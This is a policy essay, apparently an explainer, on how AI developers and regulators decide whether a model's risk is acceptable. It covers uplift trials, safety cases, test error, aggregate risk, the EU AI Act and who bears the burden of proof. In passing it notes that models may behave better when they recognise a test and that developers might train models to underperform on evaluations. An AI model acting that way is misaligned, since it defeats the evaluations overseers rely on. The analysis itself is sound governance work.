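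This is why developers hire skilled people to search for weaknesses. Their results are easier to interpret as a measure of the effort needed to find a weakness than as a failure rate. If 50 testers each spend 40 hours and find nothing, the formula gives a discovery rate of at most 3 per 2,000 hours, or one every 670 hours. Having to search that long would deter a casual attacker. But a thousand equally skilled people each trying for a 40-hour week could still make up to 60 discoveries, and the developer may not have hired anyone as good as the best attackers.

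The percentage of harmful requests a filter stops is also hard to interpret without knowing how many it will face. A filter that stops 99% of them lets through 10 a year if it faces 1,000, and 100,000 if it faces 10 million.

In the earlier example, the new model added a risk of 4 in 10,000 a year, and the developer had to remove at least three quarters of it. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts may not remove that much. Suppose each of the 20 groups makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, and a single answer is enough to give a group the model's full help. Then about 63% of the groups get that help, and the added risk is still 2.5 in 10,000 a year, well over the limit of 1 in 10,000.

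If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, only 5% of the groups succeed and the model passes, provided that no group gets a second account. The model also passes if an attack requires ten separate answers, since fewer than one group in a million would get all ten in 100 attempts. The developer therefore needs to know how the harm would happen to judge whether blocking 99% of requests is enough.

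### How much a model helps people

The same example relied on m, the factor by which a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious attempt so far to measure something like m. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

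Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model.

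The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The government's limit in the example allowed an m of 1.5. For the core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, so the models could have had no effect or one well over the limit. By a standard calculation, a trial that could reliably distinguish a rate of 6.6% from one 1.5 times as high would need about 1,100 people in each group, 14 times as many as this trial had. A government whose limit allowed success to triple could be more reassured by the result, because the whole range falls below that limit.

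Even that reassurance would apply only to novices using the models of mid-2025. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. The timing also limits the trial's value for a release decision. Participants used models already on the market, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer ones during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A developer that wanted this kind of evidence before each release would have to wait much longer than developers do now, or find a quicker substitute.

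Computer-based tests are quicker but may produce very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both results could be right, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. A developer that used the computer-based figure for m would probably overestimate the risk from novices. This may not be true for experts, who can spot a model's mistakes and already have the practical skills.

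### Combining the numbers

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate harm from test scores. They modelled the yearly harm from each of nine kinds of cyberattack as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers made little or no use of AI, then estimated how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. They ran simulations to carry the uncertainty in these estimates through to a yearly total in dollars.

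Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated experts with language models. Where the researchers could compare the two, the human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts often gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline estimates.

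Estimates are likely to differ widely when each is the product of several uncertain numbers. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in the worst case. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the likely range is closer to a factor of nine in either direction.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think publishing the numbers is useful because it shows experts exactly where they disagree. Without numbers, two people who argue about whether a risk is "moderate" may not find out that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other. A developer following their advice against using the numbers for decisions could not yet release a model solely because such an estimate was below a risk threshold.

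### The safety case

A safety case combines this evidence into one argument and shows what each part is for. Suppose a developer argues that its model adds little biological risk because five claims are true: it has identified the main ways an attacker could use the model, its tests revealed the model's full abilities, its filters work, nobody can steal the weights, and its staff would notice misuse in time. If the developer is 95% confident in each claim, and the doubts are independent, it is only 77% confident that all five are true. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, it needs 99% confidence in each claim. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues call this a known difficulty with quantifying safety cases, and add that independence is a questionable assumption.

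The chance that a safety argument is wrong can matter more than the risk calculated from it. If the yearly risk is 1 in a million when the argument is sound but 1 in 100 when it is not, and the argument has a 95% chance of being sound, the overall risk is about 5 in 10,000. Almost all of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument is unsound, so lowering the calculated risk to 1 in a billion would make hardly any difference. To meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a serious mistake to below 1%. Backup safeguards can help, but only if they do not tend to fail together.

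Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases for particular risks, but they question whether a method from mature industries suits a technology that changes so quickly. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and a well-organised document may make readers more confident than the evidence justifies. These limits are a good reason to have someone other than the developer check the safety case for flaws, but a weaker reason to do without one, because a developer that releases a model without writing down its argument relies on the same assumptions.

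### How much a developer can show

As the objection says, no developer can verify a risk of 1 in 10,000 by observing it, but a developer may be able to support a narrower claim. For example, it might claim that novices using a particular model through the developer's service, with the current filters, will be at most three times as likely to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure as they would be without it. Vishwarupe and colleagues explain that an upper limit measured in a test applies to real use only if the harm is at least as likely under test conditions as under real ones. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly meets this condition because the filters were off, although people outside a study might have more time or skill. A claim about a service also stops applying if the developer publishes the model's weights, because people can then run the model without the service's filters.

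A safety margin can allow for some of the remaining uncertainty. In the example, a developer whose estimate might be ten times too low could aim for an added risk of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Its safeguards would then have to remove 97.5% of the risk from the new model instead of 75%, and they would wrongly block more requests. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin that covers weak testing, later gains in ability and the circumvention of safeguards, but that companies often omit it.

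Developers can also act before they are sure that a model has reached a capability threshold. While assessing Astra before release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level at which it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI responded by expanding its tests of safeguards and security, without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level. This makes a false pass less likely when the tests are inconclusive, but the developer still has to show that the extra safeguards work.

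Developers can also gather evidence in stages, by releasing the model to a small group and widening access if nothing goes wrong. This works well for frequent failures. If 3,000 customers use a model for a week without a certain kind of failure, the developer can estimate that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 customers a week. Staged release can also reveal failed attacks and gaps in the filters. But it provides almost no direct evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in thousands of years, and carefully chosen early users are the least likely to attempt one. Ziosi and colleagues add that monitoring after release is still largely voluntary and fragmented.

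Finally, experts can give a range instead of a single number. Campos says that the EU code allows estimates in orders of magnitude, and gives the example of a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. All of that range is far above a limit of 1 in 10,000, so the model would fail despite the uncertainty. A model with a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 would pass. If the experts have made their ranges wide enough, uncertainty leaves the decision open only when the range includes the limit.

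The objection therefore has little force when a model is clearly too dangerous to release or clearly too weak to help an attacker. It is much stronger when a model has dangerous abilities but its safeguards have held so far, which is the case where the rule matters most. The developer then has to guess both how many attackers there are and how hard they will try.

Ziosi and colleagues list several of these difficulties as unsolved. Researchers have no agreed way to keep tests valid as models improve, or to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and human trials into one estimate. They also don't agree on how to present that estimate so that a decision-maker can use it and still understand how uncertain it is.

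## Whether meeting the thresholds shows the risk is acceptable

A developer that has set its thresholds and run its tests takes one more step before it releases a model. It reasons that the model meets every threshold, and that the residual risk is therefore acceptable. Companies seldom argue for this step, perhaps because it looks too small to need an argument. It is sound only if five other things are true:

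1. The thresholds follow from a level of risk that somebody can defend.
2. The measurements are accurate.
3. The thresholds cover all the serious risks.
4. The risks are acceptable together as well as one at a time.
5. People use the model under the conditions the developer assumed.

A model can meet every threshold even if any one of the five is false. The developer has then followed its rule but released a model whose risk is unacceptable, and its records may look the same as those of a developer that got everything right.

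### Thresholds that start from no stated risk

In the earlier example, a government tolerated a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and derived a capability threshold from it. No more than 15% of novices may complete a hard laboratory task with the model's help. Suppose a company instead sets the threshold at 30% because that sounds cautious enough. A model that helps 25% of novices complete the task would meet the company's threshold, but by the government's formula it would add a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year, three times the tolerated amount.

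In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues checked whether companies had done this work. The researchers scored the safety frameworks of the 12 companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish one, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. A company got 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

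A framework typically pairs each capability threshold with a set of safeguards. In one group of criteria, Stelling and colleagues looked for an explanation of why those safeguards would keep the residual risk below the level the company tolerates. No company demonstrated this. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, partly because it linked its security levels to particular threats. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and six companies scored 10% or less.

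Most companies had not said how much risk they tolerate, so they could hardly have explained why meeting their thresholds shows the risk is acceptable. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not say what probability of such harm would be too high. No company defined its risk tolerance by combining the severity of a harm with its probability. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around them.

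The scores are based on published documents, so they may miss careful work that a company does not publish. The researchers were not fully independent, because their employer, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI's founder, Campos, was also the first author of the paper that supplied their criteria. Anthropic's score is for a policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, readers can check the central finding, because the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

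The finding means that outsiders have to take the first premise on trust, not that any particular model is too dangerous. Even a high score would not have settled the matter, because the study measured whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good. A company could have done well on several criteria while setting its threshold far too high.

### What a pass is worth

Even a well-chosen threshold relies on a test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose 1,000 models are awaiting release and 20 of them carry an unacceptable risk. The test flags 80% of the unacceptable models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the acceptable ones (its specificity).

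| | Pass | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable models | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Unacceptable models | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

Of the 935 models that pass, four (about 0.4%) are unacceptable. Before the test, a model picked at random had a 2% chance of being unacceptable, so a pass is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that a model is acceptable. The test also holds back 49 acceptable models, about three times as many as the unacceptable ones it catches.

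How much assurance a pass gives depends on how many of the models were unacceptable before testing, which can't be worked out from the test's accuracy. If 200 of the 1,000 were unacceptable, the same test would pass 800 models, and 40 of those, or 5%, would be false passes. As models become more capable, the unacceptable share will probably rise unless safeguards keep up. If it does rise, passing the same test would give less assurance each year, even if the test stayed equally accurate.

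The risk also depends on how dangerous the four false passes are. If the test's errors are random measurement noise, most false passes will be models that are only slightly too risky. A blind spot in the test is worse, because the four could then include the most dangerous of the 20. This could happen if, for example, some models behave better when they recognise a test. If each of the four had a 1 in 10 yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within a year would be 34%.

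No developer knows how often its tests would catch an unacceptable model, because measuring that would require a supply of models already known to be unacceptable. A developer can get a partial answer by deliberately training a dangerous ability into a model and seeing whether testers find it, though they may be better at finding abilities planted this way than ones that arise in ordinary training.

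Repeated testing and fixing can also let an unacceptable model pass by luck. Suppose the developer's changes after each failure do nothing, so the model has a fresh 20% chance of passing each time. Over five attempts, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once. A developer that reports only the last test would leave out the earlier failures, which readers need to know about to interpret the pass.

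### Missing risks and changed conditions

Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined track between two and four kinds of risk, usually chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most do not explain why they leave out other risks. Cohere says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because it considers research into them methodologically immature. That may be a fair criticism of the research, but it is not evidence that the risks are small.

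Any list will also omit dangers that nobody has thought of. Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% for commitments to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework had gone further, setting up a workstream to identify new categories of risk and describing the existing categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive". A company cannot set a threshold for a danger it has not identified, so a model can pass every test and still pose that danger.

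The last premise, about conditions of use, can be true on the day of release but no longer true a year later. In the government's example, 20 groups were trying to carry out a biological attack. If a war or a new extremist movement raised that number to 60, a model that had exactly met the limit of 1 in 10,000 would now add a risk of 3 in 10,000. The model itself would be unchanged and would still pass the 15% test. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for monitoring such outside changes.

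Users can also make a released model more capable by giving it better tools or training it further. Seven companies scored 10% or less on accounting for this when they assess a model's abilities. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

### Twenty models that each pass

Suppose 20 models each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, and everyone agrees that this is acceptable for a single model. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a disaster within a year is

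1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%.

Over ten years, it is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

Someone who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance may well refuse one of almost 1 in 5, although no model has exceeded its limit.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all 20 models shared a flaw that made their disasters happen together, the chance of any disaster would stay at 1 in 1,000 a year, but all 20 would happen in the same year. The expected number of disasters would be the same as if the models were independent. An attacker can also move from one model to the next. If each model has an independent 5% chance of giving the attacker the help they want, someone who tries all 20 has a 64% chance of getting it.

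One solution is to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the models, as British regulators did with the ways Concorde could fail. To keep the total risk at about 1 in 1,000 a year, each of the 20 models would have to stay below 1 in 20,000. But the number of AI models keeps growing, and no developer knows how much risk its competitors' models carry. Somebody with access to all the estimates, most plausibly a government, would have to add them up.

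Total risk can also grow unnoticed when a limit applies to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Koessler and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whether it should include the company's own. If the baseline for each new model includes the company's previous one, ten successive models could each add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk and stay within the limit, while together adding 1 in 1,000.

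Risks can also accumulate within a single system. Twenty independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, together create a yearly chance of about 2%. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 9*) requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to reduce risk until both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". A provider that finds the risk from each hazard acceptable must therefore still assess the overall risk.

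The overall judgement under Article 9, however, covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. Read literally, this leaves out a danger that no design could reduce, even though such a danger might be the best reason not to release the system. The article also applies to each system separately, so the 20 models in the example could all comply. And it does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

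These duties are not yet in force. Under *Article 113* of the Act, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments that postponed them.

### The overall judgement in medicine

The wording of Article 9(5) closely follows the EU's rules for medical devices, whose manufacturers have more experience of judging overall risk. The main international standard for this work, ISO 14971, has separate clauses for evaluating residual risk and overall residual risk (ISO, 2019). Manufacturers must evaluate the overall residual risk of every device, even if they have already found each individual risk acceptable (Outsourced Pharma, 2021).

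Under the previous edition, a manufacturer first compared the overall residual risk with its acceptance criteria and, if the device didn't meet them, could then argue that the benefits outweighed the risk. According to *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, it was unclear which criteria applied, which individual risks counted towards the total, and whether the manufacturer could already consider benefits in the first step. The 2019 edition replaced the two steps with a single evaluation. The manufacturer must count every individual residual risk and weigh the total against the benefits of the device's intended use. The Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, adds that manufacturers may now set different criteria for the overall risk and for individual risks.

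This would be useful for AI, because a limit that suits one hazard rarely suits the combined risk of 20. The treatment of benefits is harder to copy. A pacemaker has one intended use, and the patient who bears most of the risk also gets the benefit. A general-purpose model has a great many uses, and its developer could put almost any value on them, while the victims of an attack might get none of the benefit. Article 9(5) does not mention benefits, so it is unclear whether providers may count them.

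### What compliance means in law

Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. The same presumption applies to general-purpose models and their separate obligations. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies only once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal. Even then, it holds only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirement in question.

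European standards bodies have developed EN 18228 to turn Article 9 into a detailed process. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes how it works. The provider identifies the risks, evaluates them against defined criteria, reduces them and then assesses the overall residual risk. If that is unacceptable, the provider may not put the system on the market. Release is therefore conditional on acceptable risk, but the provider makes the assessment. A provider with lax criteria could follow every step, so compliance is good evidence of an orderly process but much weaker evidence of low risk.

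The Act provides for systems that comply with it but are still dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 82* applies when a national authority finds that a high-risk system obeys the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must require the company responsible to take measures to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The EU's legislators therefore did not treat compliance as enough to show that a system's risk is acceptable, even in a law that requires an overall judgement.

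### When developers aim at the test

A threshold is usually a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the harm a rule is meant to prevent. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, collects cases in which a proxy failed to serve the rule's purpose. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so they did not violate the treaty. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that covered these missiles until 1979.

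Detailed rules can miss a new technology that lawmakers didn't expect, even when no one is looking for a loophole. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress set out detailed rules for digital recorders, which it expected to be tape machines. Its definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court found that the law didn't cover the player because it copied its music from a hard drive.

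Rules of this kind are underinclusive, meaning they miss cases that the people who wrote them would have wanted to catch. A biological threshold based on how often novices complete a laboratory task could miss a model that operates the laboratory equipment itself. It might also be overinclusive and hold back a model that is only very good at teaching people to use a pipette.

A developer under commercial pressure is likely to find such gaps sooner than a regulator. It may train a model to do badly on the tested task while leaving closely related abilities untouched, or it may produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can use the uncertainty and subjectivity of risk estimates to get the result they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". A developer can do this without anyone lying. Suppose a model's true risk is above the limit, but one in three competent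 assessors would put it below. A developer that asks five assessors independently and uses the lowest estimate has an 87% chance of passing.

A developer that writes its own rules can also change them. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model scored above them on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework of August 2025 no longer contained those thresholds. xAI may have had good reasons for removing them, but without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the thresholds were flawed or just inconvenient.

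### The case for a fixed test

Every objection so far also applies to speed limits, a comparison that *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A limit of 55 miles an hour permits some dangerous driving and forbids some safe driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than a rule to "drive safely". A proxy that is wrong in some cases can still be the better rule if the alternative leaves each driver or police officer to decide what is safe.

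The same is true of a fixed test for AI models. A developer that knows the threshold a year in advance can build the safeguards it will need. An outsider with the results can tell whether the developer kept its word, which is much harder when a framework refers only to "severe" or "acceptable" risk. Fixing the threshold in advance also limits motivated reasoning. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave companies partly support using more fixed thresholds, because companies lost marks for vague language and a lack of numbers.

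Critics cannot reasonably demand that a pass rule out all risk, since aviation and nuclear regulators do not demand that either. A panel of experts that judged each model without thresholds would also pass some models whose risk is unacceptable and fail some whose risk is acceptable, and there is no particular reason to think it would make these errors less often. Its members would lack the same data, and the developer could lobby them.

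This defence is a strong argument against replacing thresholds with judgement, but a much weaker one for using thresholds alone. Police can stop a driver who is swerving at 50 miles an hour, because dangerous driving is an offence even below the speed limit. Companies with voluntary frameworks also set their own thresholds, which drivers cannot do with speed limits.

### What to add to a pass

An overall judgement is the most direct remedy for risks that are acceptable individually but not together. It also lets a reviewer object that a serious risk is missing from the list or that the test measured the wrong thing. But it brings back the discretion that thresholds are supposed to limit. One solution is to allow the reviewer to hold back a model that passed the thresholds, but not to release one that failed them. Article 82 of the AI Act similarly lets authorities demand changes to a system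 that complies, but does not excuse one that doesn't. To keep the process predictable, the rules could require the reviewer to state which of the five premises is false, and why.

Monitoring after release reveals little about very rare catastrophes, but it helps developers check their assumptions. A developer can track how many people try to get around its filters, how often they succeed and whether they share their methods. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) similarly says that medical-device makers should review pre-market assumptions against post-market data at set intervals, and hold extra reviews when new risks appear. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires providers to evaluate risks found through monitoring.

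It helps to decide beforehand which observations would count against the claim that the risk is acceptable. For models that needed its stronger safeguards, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still within the accepted range. By contrast, Google DeepMind's earlier framework said that the safety case "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models, but the next version said only that it "may be updated if deemed necessary".

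A clearance could also have an expiry date. Suppose a developer estimates that a model adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 a year, and expects better tools and shared methods of attack to double that risk every six months. The model would then reach the limit of 1 in 10,000 after a year, so its clearance should last less than a year. Microsoft has promised to test at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. An expiry date is stricter than a promise to test again, because a model stays on the market if a promised test is late, but the developer has to withdraw it if its clearance expires.

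Re-testing works best with a different test. Suppose the 935 models that passed in the earlier example take a second test that is equally accurate and makes errors independent of the first test's. It would catch about three of the four false passes, but it would also hold back 47 acceptable models. If the second test misses the same problems as the first, it may catch none of the four and still hold back some acceptable models. Whether the second test is worthwhile depends on how much harm the four could do and how long the 47 would have to wait.

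Expiry has little effect on a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone with a copy can keep using it. Monitoring is also harder, because the developer no longer sees what people ask the model to do. Almost all checking therefore has to happen before release, which is a good reason to require a second independent test, a wider safety margin or both.

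## Who must prove what

Many tests of an AI model are inconclusive, so a rule about release has to settle what happens in that case. The legal term "burden of proof" covers both who has to produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. A law can assign these two burdens to different parties. The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be, is a separate choice.

### One result, two decisions

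The same measurements can lead to opposite release decisions, depending on who must prove what. In the earlier example, a model was allowed to multiply an attacker's chance of success by at most 1.5. The trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive on whether that limit was met, because the 95% range for the core tasks ran from 0.69 to 2.35. Developers could release the model if a regulator had to show that it exceeds the limit, but they would have to hold it back if they had to show that it meets the limit.

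The standard of proof matters as much as the default. If we treat the range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 70% chance that the true figure is below 1.5. A developer would therefore succeed if it had to show only that its model was more likely than not within the limit, but would fail if it had to show this with 95% confidence.

A simple calculation links the standard to the cost of mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model's risk is acceptable, F the cost of a false pass and B the cost of a false block. Releasing the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and holding it back has an expected cost of pB. Release is therefore better when

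p > F / (F + B).

If wrongly releasing a model is as harmful as wrongly suspending it, the developer needs to show only that the probability that its remaining risk is acceptable is above 50%. If wrongly releasing it is 19 times as harmful, that probability must be above 95%. This calculation leaves out the option of waiting for a better test, which is worth more when that test is nearly finished.

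A real dispute of this kind arose over the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold. In response, a company would add safeguards if its policy were to act whenever it could not rule out a crossing, but not if it acted only on proof of one.

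### Drugs, supplements and chemicals

US drug law has switched from allowing the sale of new drugs by default to blocking it by default. From 1938, a company had to submit evidence of safety before it sold a new drug, but it could generally start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required the FDA's approval before any sale. It also required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. The manufacturer must now produce the evidence, and the FDA refuses approval if that evidence falls short. The manufacturer does not have to show that the drug is harmless, because the FDA weighs the risks against the benefits for the use on the label.

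The FDA regulates dietary supplements under nearly the opposite rule from the one for drugs. Under a 1994 law, manufacturers can sell most supplements without approval, and if the government claims in court that one is unsafe, it must prove it. The FDA proposed restricting supplements containing ephedra, a herbal stimulant, in 1997 but did not ban them until 2004. Whether a capsule counts as a drug or a supplement depends largely on what its maker claims it does.

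The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, separates the two duties. Under the heading "No data, no market", it requires companies to register most substances that they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year, and to supply more data for larger quantities. Registration does not establish that a substance is safe, and authorities that want to restrict it generally have to show an unacceptable risk. For a list of especially dangerous substances, the burden shifts to the company, which needs permission to use them and must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

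An AI law modelled on ordinary REACH registration would be weaker than conditional release. A developer would have to hand over its test results, but it could release the model even if the results were inconclusive.

Drug law is closer to conditional release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use it as one precedent for regulating AI, along with the licensing of aircraft and nuclear reactors. They like that regulators follow a drug through each stage of development, and they want developers to make a safety case before development begins. Such a case would be difficult to make for an AI model whose abilities nobody can predict before training.

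The comparison with drug approval is weakest on what the applicant has to prove. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, at a stated dose, in a stated group of patients. A general-purpose model has no such list. The FDA does not judge every use of a drug either, since doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but doctors are not trying to hurt people, as some users of a model may be. In a drug trial, researchers also observe harm to the patients who take the drug, whereas the worst harms from an AI model could fall on people who never used it.

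REACH partly addresses the problem of many uses by generally requiring a business to assess its own use of a chemical if the supplier's assessment does not cover it. A similar rule could work for a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, but a terrorist would ignore it.

### Why the burden might fall on developers

Developers have most of the evidence about a model's risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A regulator that had to prove a model dangerous would first have to get this information from the developer. The main exception is the number of likely attackers, which intelligence agencies can estimate better.

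The choice of default also affects how much evidence is produced. A trial large enough to settle the question above would need about 14 times as many participants as the one by Hong and colleagues. If inconclusive results allow release, a developer has little reason to pay for the larger trial, which might find a problem. If inconclusive results prevent release, the developer has a strong reason to pay for it, but also a reason to choose a test that is easy to pass, so somebody else would need to approve the test's design.

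There is also an argument from fairness, since the developer creates the risk and profits from it. This is a good reason to make developers pay for the tests, but a weaker one for making everyone wait for the results, because a delay also hurts users who did nothing to create the risk.

Finally, developers can usually do the most to reduce the risk, because they control most of the safeguards. A regulator can only allow the release or refuse it. But some useful defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, are outside the developer's control, and it would be odd to hold a model back for years because a government had neglected them.

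### Objections to that burden

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, but a law can require proof of narrower claims about listed harms. For some harms, even a narrow claim may be impossible to prove. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could verify. If she is right, a high standard of proof for that risk would block every capable model, including those whose risk is acceptable, while a low standard would allow models to be released on weak evidence. Legislators would have to choose between these mistakes, and the formula above shows what that choice depends on.

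Another objection is that the cost of providing evidence would fall hardest on small companies. If the evidence cost $30 million per model, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $30 billion, but 60% for one that earns $50 million. A law could protect most small companies by exempting models with weak abilities, much as REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires less data on substances made or imported in small quantities. The exemption would not help a small company with a very capable model, or a group that publishes the weights of such a model and earns nothing from them.

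Large companies might also gain through regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of those people work for the models' developers. An agency that hires them and borrows their methods may end up requiring tests that established developers already pass. Leaving the burden of proof with the agency does not solve this, because an agency depends even more on the companies for information when it has to prove that a model is dangerous. Under either rule, it would help if the agency paid enough to train and keep its own experts.

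Others worry more about officials than about companies. Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) describes how China began requiring security assessments and registration for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Loesel fears that a US administration could similarly begin by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons and later ask why a model's answers contradict federal policy. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-approval for AI models would slow innovation without improving safety* (2026) adds that even an informal arrangement would leave companies unsure how much influence the government has over their releases.

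The events of June 2026 support this concern. An executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Center for American Progress. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the promise of no licensing "means nothing" if officials can restrict a model whenever they are alarmed. In October, the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) calls for clear limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies.

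But these officials acted without an approval law. A statute that required published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal could leave them less discretion than they have now. It would also need a deadline, because an agency can delay a model indefinitely, without ever refusing it, by asking for more tests. Legislators would also have to decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Under the US drug law of 1938, a company could sell its drug if the agency had not decided in time. That rule protects developers from a slow agency, but it also rewards them for submitting more evidence than the agency can read.

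### When precaution forbids everything

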